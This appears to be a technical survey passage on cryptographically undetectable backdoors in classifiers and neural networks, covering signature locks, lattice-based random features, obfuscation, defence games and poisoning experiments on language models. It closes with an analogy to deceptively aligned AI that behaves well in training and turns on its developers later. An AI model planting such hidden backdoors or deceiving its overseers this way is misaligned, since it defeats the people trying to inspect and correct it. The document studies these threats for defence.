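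The detector's designer may know everything about both procedures except the key, and can train any number of clean classifiers for comparison. In Christiano's proposed experiment, the defender committed to a method before the attacker chose a backdoor. Here, no efficient detector succeeds even though the attacker commits first.

Undetectability implies that ĥ is about as accurate as h, because otherwise comparing their accuracy would distinguish them. Undetectability is also always relative to a particular Train. A network with a strange extra component might look normal for one training method but obviously unusual for another.

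### A lock that no tester can open

With the simplest backdoor, the classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a password, and then it gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Testers will practically never guess a long password, but anyone who reads the code can find it. Anyone who sees one altered input can also copy the password into other inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature, which computers use to check that a software update came from its maker. The signer uses a private key to sign any message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the message. In a secure scheme, a forger who has the public key and signatures on many messages of her choice has a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

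The backdoored classifier ĥ treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, ĥ gives the answer the message specifies. Otherwise, as on practically every ordinary input, it gives the same answer as h. The first theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, this backdoor is black-box undetectable for any classifier, however the firm trained it.

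The proof uses a successful tester to forge signatures. Suppose a tester makes a thousand queries per run and answers "backdoored" one percentage point more often for ĥ than for h. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a run with no such query gives her the same outputs from both and cannot contribute to the difference. At least 1% of her runs on ĥ must include a query with a valid signature.

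Checking a signature takes only the public key, so a forger without the private key can build ĥ, let the tester query it, and check each query for a valid signature. At least 1% of the time, she finds a forged signature among the queries. A secure signature scheme rules this out, so the tester cannot exist. The argument applies only to efficient testers, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature until it found a valid one.

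Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. They show that the check can fit into a network with only a few layers, which might make it less conspicuous, but they prove nothing about whether a reader would notice it. A reader who finds the check knows that the model has a backdoor and can remove it, or run a copy of the check on every input to catch any that would activate the backdoor.

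But the reader still cannot produce a trigger, because the code contains only the public key. Even with the whole model in hand, finding a single input on which ĥ and h differ requires forging a signature, which is infeasible. Detecting a backdoor and finding its trigger are therefore separate problems, and for this backdoor, reading the code makes only detection easy.

The signature also prevents an observer from making new inputs that trigger the backdoor, even after seeing thousands of altered inputs alongside their originals, because each new one needs a fresh signature. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

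### Random features that are not random

The second theorem covers a detector that reads everything, but only for classifiers trained in a particular way. In learning with random Fourier features, a method from 2007, the classifier has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each entry of x, and gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The gᵢ and bᵢ stay fixed once drawn, and training sets the weights wᵢ.

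The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. He draws the gᵢ from a distribution that depends on a secret key s, chosen so that gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 3.6) is about −0.81. The weighted sum then changes sign too, whatever the trained weights are, unless it was already almost zero.

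In three dimensions the tampering would be obvious, because honest vectors form a round cloud while the attacker's lie in thin parallel layers. Researchers call this layered distribution "Gaussian pancakes". But in hundreds of dimensions, a detector that isn't given the direction of s can project the vectors onto a great many other directions and find only an ordinary bell curve.

The belief that no efficient detector can find the layers rests on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. The lattice built from (5, 2) and (7, 3), for example, contains the much shorter vector (1, 0), because 3 × (5, 2) − 2 × (7, 3) = (1, 0). Finding the shortest vector is easy in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient way to find even a roughly shortest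 one, with or without a quantum computer. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard for quantum computers. One is to estimate the length of the shortest vector, and the other is to find a full set of independent short vectors. In both, the answer is allowed to be off by a factor that grows as a fixed power of the dimension.

A detector for the backdoor would solve these problems. Suppose someone wants to know whether a batch of vectors is honest or layered. She uses them as the gᵢ, draws the bᵢ, trains the weights on any data she likes, and gives the finished classifier to the detector. This classifier is exactly what Train would have produced if the vectors were honest, or what Backdoor would have produced if they were layered, so she can use the detector's output to tell which kind she has. Earlier work had shown that an efficient method for recognising layered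 vectors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate lattice problems on every lattice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and simpler proof that starts from the older learning-with-errors problem and needs no quantum step.

The training data don't help the detector, because the argument still holds when she has all the data. Asking the seller for the random numbers he used doesn't help either, because those numbers are the gᵢ, which are already part of the classifier. A buyer who repeated the training with them would get exactly the same weights and learn nothing about whether the numbers were random.

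Collins and colleagues ran standard statistical tests on backdoored and clean classifiers of this kind and found no detectable difference. Their result is much weaker evidence than the theorem, which covers every efficient test, but the theorem concerns only what happens as the problem grows. At a fixed size, the backdoor may be poorly protected. Making the key less conspicuous, by having it change fewer inputs, also shrinks the lattice problem that protects it. In a classifier with 10,000 inputs, the proof allows a key that changes only 100 of them, but the hardness then comes from lattices of about 100 dimensions, and computers can already find the shortest vectors of many lattices that size.

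This backdoor is also easy to copy. Although it is completely hidden in the weights, someone who catches one altered input and has the original can subtract the original from the altered input to get the key, s, and then add s to any input.

### What the theorem means for robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. Much research aims to train classifiers that have no adversarial examples, and to certify that they have none. Suppose some training method always succeeded, and an attacker had a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. Every input would have an adversarial example in the attacker's classifiers. An efficient certifier that passed the honestly trained classifiers and failed the attacker's would detect the backdoor, so no such certifier can exist. The argument also applies to future training methods, if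 they have backdoors of this kind.

Random Fourier features are not a robust method of that sort. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that one can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the backdoored classifier without the key than the key provides, so the key is only a convenience for its owner. The method that finds them must also work on honestly trained classifiers, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor.

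Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This holds for every classifier if the buyer can only make queries. For a buyer who can also read the weights, they prove it only for random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, for a similar network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. They call their construction a proof of concept, and most networks in use today are trained in all their layers. They also suspect that backdoors planted by doctoring the training data, the usual method in experiments, do not meet their definition of undetectable, because doctored examples tend to leave statistical traces.

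### Wider classes through obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues noted that obfuscating the signature check with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) was not enough to extend the result to every network, because iO only hides which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. The obfuscated program looks nothing like a network produced directly by gradient descent, so a buyer who expects an ordinary network would see that the seller had modified it.

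Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that the honest seller also obfuscates every model before releasing it, to protect his trade secrets and the privacy of the people in his training data. He converts the trained network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and converts the result back into a network. They prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, any training method followed by this procedure admits a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

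iO hides the differences between two programs only if they agree on every input, and a backdoored model disagrees with the clean one on some inputs. A standard argument in cryptography still makes iO useful here by adding to the model a check that no input can pass. The check uses a generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string, and it passes only if part of the input is a seed that produces a certain stored string.

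Suppose first that the stored string is random. Almost certainly no seed produces it, so the check never passes and the model computes the same function as the clean model. If the two models are the same size, iO makes them indistinguishable. Now suppose the seller generates the stored string from a seed that he keeps, so he can pass the check. Only the string has changed, and no efficient observer can tell a generated string from a random one. The backdoored model is therefore indistinguishable from the model with the random string, and so from the clean model.

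Anyone who sees an input that opens this simple lock can open it again, because the input contains the seed. Kalavasis and colleagues obtain the stronger, non-replicable version. They also extend the attack to language models. Text can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts, so they assume there is a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking sentences.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, since nobody can yet run iO on a program of any useful size. The result also depends on the buyer accepting obfuscated models. If she insists on a network left unmodified after training by gradient descent, the theorem no longer applies, and she has reason to refuse any obfuscated network a seller sends.

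### A key that honest networks contain too

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for deep networks that doesn't need obfuscation or rely on any unproved assumption to stay hidden. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions.

The first layer must multiply the input by a matrix A whose entries are drawn at random from a bell curve and stay fixed during training. This matrix must reduce the n inputs to a much smaller number m of outputs. Training may adjust the remaining layers freely, but together they must be "bi-Lipschitz", meaning they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness levels.

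The key z is a list of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and the remaining layers cannot make the difference large. Anyone who has z can therefore turn any input into another that differs in every entry but gives nearly the same final output, whereas the backdoors above flip a label with a tiny change to the input. An attacker could use such pairs to create false matches in a system that compares images by their outputs.

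A matrix with a single row shows where such keys come from. If the row is (1.7, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5), then z = (1, −1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1.7 − 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. None of the 32 choices of signs comes closer to zero. Each extra entry doubles the number of choices, so in long rows the best choice brings the sum very close to zero, although finding it becomes very hard. More rows make cancellation rarer because one z must work for all of them, but if n is large enough compared with m, nearly every random matrix has many good keys.

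A clean network therefore also contains keys, but its maker doesn't know any. The attacker chooses z first and then draws a random matrix to fit it. If every matrix had the same number of keys, this would produce each matrix exactly as often as drawing it honestly. The number varies a little, so matrices with more keys come up slightly more often. Most of the proof shows how small this variation is.

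The result applies even to detectors with unlimited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference between clean and backdoored networks by total variation distance, the largest advantage that any test could have, and show that it is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With enough time, someone could find the secret in the hashed function or in random Fourier features and so confirm the backdoor, but here they could list every key in the network and still be unsure whether the seller knew one of them.

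The remaining difference is small, but a simple test detects much of it. Fitting the matrix to z makes its entries slightly smaller on average, so the test adds up their squares. If n is a million and m is 100, the expected total is 100,000,000 for a clean matrix and about 99,999,900 for a backdoored one, while chance moves the total by around 14,000. A guess based on this total is right about 50.14% of the time. A buyer would need about 340,000 separately made matrices from the same seller to be right 98% of the time.

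That advantage is too large for the usual cryptographic definition, because √(m/n) shrinks only as a fixed power of n, and only if m does not grow too fast. The guarantee is stronger than computational indistinguishability because it covers detectors with unlimited computing power, but weaker because it allows a noticeable advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues assume that lattice problems are hard in order to prove a separate claim, that no efficient outsider without z can find pairs nearly as close as the owner's. They define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap the owner gets. This ratio is at least about 2^(n/m) divided by the product of √(nm) and the distortion of the later layers. An outsider with unlimited computation could find a key by exhaustive search, and the owner would then have no advantage.

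They also suggest that a trainer could use z honestly, by publishing it to prove that a network is hers, since nobody else could feasibly have found it.

Their experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. They trained a network on small greyscale photographs of clothing, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs from the first layer. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) about 8, so the theorem guarantees neither good concealment nor any backdoor strength. In separate tests on matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted keys gave results around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03 to 0.13. But random matrices of those shapes almost never have keys that good, so a detector with unlimited computing power could recognise the planted ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient detectors would still fail, but leave the question open.

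Ordinary classifiers probably fall outside the theorem as well. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes must reduce its data to ten numbers at the end, and that reduction can bring distant points together, which the second condition forbids. The clothing network avoided this by producing a long list of numbers for each picture, which a separate program could use to classify it.

The theorems differ in what they allow the detector, and in whether someone who sees the backdoor in use can copy it:

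| Theorem | Honest models it covers | Detector it defeats | Assumption behind the concealment | Easy to copy once seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random features | Efficient, reads weights and data | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
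| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest sellers obfuscate | Efficient, reads weights | iO and one-way functions exist | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under the three conditions | Unlimited, reads weights, up to a small advantage | None | Yes |

### Remedies that need no detection

A buyer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still try to disable any backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail, because any network has an equivalent version, about three times as large, that gradient descent cannot change at all. This version consists of three copies of the original that vote on the answer. Slightly changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the output,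 so it leaves every weight unchanged.

A buyer would probably notice that further training had no effect. But the signature lock usually survives training without this trick. Its check fails on every input the buyer can produce, so in a typical design gradient descent gets no signal to change the check, while the rest of the network trains normally. It is an open question whether the backdoor in random features would survive if the buyer then trained the hidden layer.

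Another remedy works while the model is in use. The buyer makes several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the model's outputs. Suppose the input is a single number, the output is always between −1 and 1, and the average covers all inputs within a distance of 1. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, their ranges overlap by 95%, so their averages can differ by at most 0.1, however the seller built the model. A backdoor that moves the input by only 0.1 can then no longer turn an averaged output near 1 into one near −1.

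Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that output a number in a limited range, and it takes only a fixed number of runs per input. Averaging reduces accuracy by blurring the model's answers, so the result stays close to the truth only if the correct answer changes smoothly from one input to the next. The blur gets worse as the noise increases.

The buyer also has to know roughly how far the backdoor moves an input, and use noise on a larger scale. A seller who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with larger changes, and error-correcting codes can keep a signature readable despite some noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary inputs. Averaging also doesn't help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because it makes outputs more alike, which is what their attacker wants.

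The most direct remedy for the white-box backdoors in random layers is to not let the seller draw the random numbers. Both the random-feature backdoor and the one from 2026 differ from the honest procedure only in how those numbers are drawn. The buyer can supply them instead, or several servers can produce them together. For example, each server could commit to a random string before seeing the others, and then the servers combine the strings with ⊕. The result is random as long as one server is honest.

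The buyer then needs to know that the seller used these numbers and trained as agreed. Cryptographic methods let the seller prove that a long computation ran correctly, and the buyer can check the proof with far less work than the computation took. Producing the proof, however, takes the seller considerably more work than the training alone. The proof must also cover the source of the random numbers, because a proof of the training alone would not expose an attacker who did train as agreed.

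Verified training also requires the buyer to specify the training procedure, which is reasonable if she only needs someone else's computers. Many buyers also need the seller's expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it for future work. A seller who designs the architecture and the training method can build the backdoor into the design, and a proof that he followed the design would not reveal it.

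## Learning from samples to catch a backdoor trigger at run time

A buyer who cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor may still be able to catch the trigger when the model is in use, because the attacker has to submit the trigger to activate the backdoor. The buyer then has both the model and the suspect input to examine. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues model this as a game between an attacker and a defender. They prove that a defender with unlimited time can often win by looking only at inputs and outputs, and that a defender with limited time sometimes cannot win even with the full code.

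### The game, move by move

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. Both players know the class F that the functions must come from, for example all circuits up to a certain size. The defender first commits to a detection method, and the attacker knows this method when he makes his choices. The game then has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
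2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different output on the trigger, f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the pair.

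The defender wins if she accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. She also wins if f* breaks the rule in step 3, so an attacker who has no legal f* gains nothing. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender has white-box access to whichever function she receives and can run it on as many random inputs from D as she likes. If she receives f*, she never sees f.

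The defender's task is in one respect easier than judging the hashed function, where both reasons led to the output 1 and so the output could not distinguish them. The backdoor changes the output on the trigger, so a defender who could work out what f would have output on the suspect input would only need to compare that with the actual output.

### Why chance draws the trigger

If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, he could win even with a very simple class of functions. Christiano and colleagues use indicator functions, which each output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose D is the uniform distribution over 20-bit strings, of which there are about a million.

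After seeing x*, the attacker lets f be the indicator of x* and f* the indicator of another input, chosen at random, so the unusual output at x* is in f rather than f*. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million. In the clean case, the defender receives the indicator of one random input, together with a second random input on which it outputs 0. In the backdoored case, she receives exactly the same kind of pair, so she can only guess.

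Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before the trigger x* is drawn at random. Suppose he picks the indicator of an input a. The trigger is then almost certainly some other input, on which f outputs 0. So f* must output 1 on x*, and the only function in the class that does so is the indicator of x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output on the suspect input is 1. She errs only if the random draw is a, which has a probability of about one in a million.

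### How freely the functions can vary

The main theorem is about defenders with unlimited computing time. It depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of F, which measures how freely the functions in F can vary. F shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in F produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that F shatters.

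The indicator functions shatter any single input, because one of them outputs 1 there and the rest output 0. They don't shatter any two inputs, because none of them outputs 1 on both. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are a million of them. The class of functions that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it has VC dimension 2. These functions shatter {3, 8}, since an interval can contain both numbers, either one or neither. They don't shatter {3, 5, 8} or any other three numbers, because an interval that contains the smallest and the largest also contains the middle one.

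Shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ different functions, so if r bits are enough to describe every function in the class, the VC dimension is at most r. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the lowest chance of failure the defender can achieve is proportional to dε until it reaches one half. Her chance of success therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes negligible compared with 1/d.

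The attacker has a strategy, based on a shattered set of d inputs, which shows that the defender cannot do better. He chooses D so that d − 1 of these inputs have probability ε each and the last input has the rest. For f, he picks random labels on the d − 1 inputs. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of them, he flips only its label, and shattering guarantees that F contains the resulting function. The labels are still random after the flip, so the clean and backdoored pairs look the same. If d is 100 and ε is 1%, these 99 inputs have 99% of the probability, and the defender can barely beat guessing. If ε is one in a million, they come up only about once in 10,000 draws, and this strategy makes her fail about 0.005% of the time.

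### A vote among fresh copies

To win when ε is small, the defender runs the function she was given on a batch of random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspect input. She repeats this with many fresh batches and rejects the suspect input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output on it. Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from earlier work on doctored training data.

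If the function is f*, a batch will usually contain no input on which f* and f disagree. Its examples are then also correct examples of f, so the prediction is of f's output, which differs from f*'s output on the trigger.

For the predictions, the proof uses a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that needs m − 1 examples and is wrong with probability at most d/m. Indicator functions are the easiest case. The learner predicts 0 unless the special input is already in the batch of m − 1 examples and the suspect input matches it. The batch and the suspect input together make m random draws, and the prediction is wrong only if the special input appears for the first time in the last draw. Every order of the draws is equally likely, so this happens with probability at most 1/m.

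Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), which gives batches of 200,000 examples. A batch then has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which f and f* disagree. A prediction from a batch with no such input is wrong at most about 0.05% of the time.

In the clean case, the defender fails only if at least half of the votes are wrong. On average at most 0.05% of them are, so this happens with probability at most 0.1%. In the backdoored case, half of the votes can be wrong only if at least a quarter come from contaminated batches or at least a quarter are plain prediction errors. On average at most a fifth of the batches are contaminated, so with many votes it is very unlikely that a quarter come from contaminated batches. The probability that a quarter are plain prediction errors is at most 0.2%. The two cases are equally likely, so she fails at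 most about 0.15% of the time. With 2,000 votes, which take 400 million examples, contaminated batches add less than 0.003 percentage points to this.

The batch has to be much larger than d and smaller than 1/ε, so the method requires ε to be much smaller than 1/d. With 2,000 examples per batch, the failure bound rises to about 15% because the predictions become less accurate. With five million, a typical batch could contain five inputs on which f and f* disagree, and the copy might learn the backdoor too.

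The defender uses her access to the code only to run the function. She never looks at intermediate values, and the inputs in her batches are random rather than chosen. For this kind of backdoor, a discriminator with black-box access is therefore as good as any other, up to a constant factor in the failure rate, if computing time is unlimited.

The defender can also exploit the attacker's constraint without learning a copy. A small ε forces the attacker to choose a function that is unusual for its class, so the defender can look for a more typical one that behaves almost identically. She could pick a random function from F, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which it differs from the function she was given. Christiano and colleagues show that this works almost as well as the vote.

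### When the attacker chooses the input

The bound d/m on prediction errors is an average over random inputs, so an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one of the few inputs on which the predictions usually fail. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can choose the trigger but has no control over the task. Nature determines the distribution of inputs and the correct answers, and the answers must follow a fairly simple pattern.

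Suppose the correct output for a number x is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, and the seller has corrupted the model's output for x = 20. The buyer can recover the correct output without querying 20. She picks a random number, say 65, and queries the model on 20 + 65 = 85 and on 65. The model returns 90 and 51, and the difference is 39, the correct output for 20. The seller could not prepare for this because each query on its own is a random number. If the model is also wrong on a few other inputs, the buyer can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

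Averaging the model's outputs over small random changes to an input would not protect her, because a seller who knows which input he wants to corrupt can also corrupt every input near it. In the example, her questions can fall anywhere among the possible inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. The buyer never learns whether there was a backdoor, but with only black-box access she gets essentially the same answer as she would have without one. They prove this for correct answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes those depending on only a few input bits. These patterns are much simpler than anything people train large models for, but the researchers see the results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real systems.

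### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method behind the vote can take exponential time, so an efficient defender needs an efficient learner. Valiant gave the standard definition. A class F is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm, given random examples of any f in F from any distribution D, finds with probability at least 1 − δ̃ a program that disagrees with f on at most a share ε̃ of inputs drawn from D. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε̃ and 1/δ̃, and the program it finds must also run efficiently.

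For example, suppose f outputs 1 for every speed at or above an unknown limit. After 1,000 random examples, the learner estimates the limit as the lowest speed labelled 1. The estimate is wrong for more than 1% of inputs only if none of the examples fell into the 1% of inputs just above the true limit. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

If a class is efficiently PAC learnable, an efficient defender can run the same vote with the efficient learner. The proof uses 922 votes for a failure rate of at most 1%. Efficient defence still requires ε to be below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ, because even a defender with unlimited time fails when ε is too large.

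A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in the random-oracle model, where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. An example is the class with one function for each n-bit key, where the function returns the table's entry for the key followed by the input. The examples look like coin tosses to someone who doesn't know the key, and there are 2ⁿ keys to try, so learning is infeasible. Defence is trivial because any two of these functions disagree on about half of the inputs, which leaves the attacker with no legal f*, so the defender can accept every input.

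That victory means little, so Christiano and colleagues enlarge the class by letting each function make an exception for one input. The attacker can now always add a backdoor while staying within the class. But the exception is written in the function's description, so the defender can check whether it applies to the suspect input. This check requires white-box access, because an efficient defender who could only query the function would see one random-looking bit on the suspect input whether or not it was an exception.

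They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the random table, but have not proved it. One obstacle is that two keys might produce nearly the same function, which would give the attacker a legal move. They still have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### All circuits of polynomial size

If one-way functions exist and F contains all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender with black-box access can reliably detect the trigger. The attacker lets f be a pseudorandom function with a secret key and flips its output on x* to make f*. If f were truly random, the clean and backdoored pairs would have exactly the same distribution, because flipping a uniformly random bit leaves it uniformly random. An efficient defender who could tell the pairs apart could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one.

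A defender who has the function's code could spot the line that makes an exception for the trigger x*, unless the attacker hides it. Christiano and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can hide this line from every efficient defender. Besides iO, the attacker needs a pseudorandom function with a key K that he can puncture at x*. The punctured key computes the function correctly on every input except x*, and someone who has only that key cannot efficiently distinguish the true output on x* from a random bit.

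One-way functions are enough to build puncturable keys. The construction is a tree with the key at its root, in which a generator turns each random-looking string into two new ones, one for the next bit 0 and one for the next bit 1. With 3-bit inputs, the output on 011 comes from following the branches 0, 1 and 1. To puncture the key at 011, one discards the root and publishes the strings at 1, 00 and 010, which lead to the other seven inputs but not to 011. For a 128-bit input, a punctured key consists of 128 strings.

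The attacker's f is an obfuscated program that contains K. His f* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and, for x*, a stored bit opposite to the true one. The proof also uses an intermediate program f̃, which never appears in the game:

| Obfuscated program | Key inside | Output on x* |
|---|---|---|
| f | K | True bit, computed from K |
| f̃ | K punctured at x* | True bit, stored |
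| f* | K punctured at x* | Opposite bit, stored |

The proof moves from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

(f, x) = (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*)

The first two pairs have the same distribution because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random, so the trigger is just another random input to f. In the second step, f and f̃ compute the same function, so after padding to equal size, iO makes them indistinguishable even to someone who knows x*.

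The last step changes only the stored bit. If a defender could detect this change, anyone with a punctured key and a bit that might or might not be the true output on x* could build the program around that bit, obfuscate it, and run the defender's method on the result to tell whether the bit was the true output or its opposite. The punctured key is supposed to prevent this.

The result does not contradict the theorem about unlimited defenders, because the defender here has more than enough information but too little time to use it. The functions f and f* disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ. If n is 128 and a million bits describe each circuit, the vote would fail less than once in 10³¹ games, but no efficient method can make the predictions the vote requires. If the defender knew K, she would win easily, because she could compute the true output on the suspect input and compare.

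### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues suggest shallow circuits as a possible natural class where defence is easier than learning. A circuit with n input bits is shallow if the longest path from an input to the output grows only in proportion to log n. Learning shallow circuits is infeasible if it is hard to find cube roots modulo a product of two large primes, as in RSA, but nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists.

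*Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) gives a general way to build shallow pseudorandom functions under assumptions that include learning with errors and learning parity with noise. It starts from weaker functions that look random only on random inputs and strengthens them to withstand chosen queries, increasing the depth by at most a constant factor. Flipping the output of such a function on one input x* adds only a few layers, because a shallow circuit can check whether its input equals x*. The argument against black-box defenders therefore applies to shallow circuits too, and an efficient defence would have to read the circuit.

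The paper is not about backdoors and does not settle what someone who can read the circuit could achieve. The full attack would require an obfuscator whose output is shallow, and a shallow pseudorandom function does not provide one. As of October 2026, the question appears to be open.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

The attack on polynomial-size circuits lets the attacker write f* directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of doctored training examples. A hidden rule decides which inputs are triggers. If training on the doctored examples plants the rule, one can predict whether a new input is a trigger by running the trained model on it and checking whether the backdoor activates. The training procedure therefore learns the rule efficiently. A defender with as many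 labelled examples could run the same procedure and predict triggers equally well, so a rule too hard for her to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In each case the attacker trained a model on data with 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained the same kind of model to recognise triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

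With the easy rule, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. With the hard rule, both did no better than chance on new inputs. The attacker's models still reached 82–87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, and Kaneko notes that at this size the hard rule defeats gradient descent specifically.

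The defender in these experiments has a large advantage over ARC's, who has no labelled triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko replaced the correct labels with ones obtained from the backdoored model. The model's trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. A search program proposed likely triggers, and the model's response to each determined its label. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as it had with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Under the theorem, learning the rule is no longer an obstacle, but finding triggers to learn from can still be hard.

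### The analogy with a deceptive model

Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can act against its developers later. In the analogy, f is a model that cooperates on every input, f* is a deceptive model, D is the distribution of training inputs, and x* is an input that indicates that training is over. Ordinary training takes the place of the attacker, so the backdoor arises without anyone planting it.

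Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε would probably be small enough for the vote in the theorem about unlimited defenders to work. Developers tend to use training sets whose size grows with the number of parameters, and so roughly with the VC dimension d. A deceptive model that misbehaved on more than about 1/d of inputs would therefore often do so during training, and training would correct it.

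But the vote works only because the trigger is chosen at random, and a deceptive model would use its own reasoning to choose the inputs on which it misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center also points out that training fresh copies might reproduce the problem, since a similar training process made the original deceptive. Other ways of looking for a more normal function may fail too. A method that prefers simple, general functions could favour the deceptive model over the cooperative one if planning towards a goal is a deep and general strategy.

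Defences that examine how the model reached an output might carry over better. Some part of the computation presumably detects that the model is no longer in training, and that part would be active on the trigger but inactive on most other inputs. Such a defence exists for decision trees and takes no longer than running the tree once.

The theorem about polynomial-size circuits is a reason for caution about this approach, although Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their punctured and obfuscated program. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how these networks work.

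Access to the training process could help, just as the key K would let the defender win the game. The Alignment Research Center concludes that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible even under worst-case assumptions. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

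It is uncertain how far this comparison holds. A record of the attacker's work would contain the key K in plain form, but a record of training may contain no equivalent, because gradient descent may never produce a secret in a separate form.

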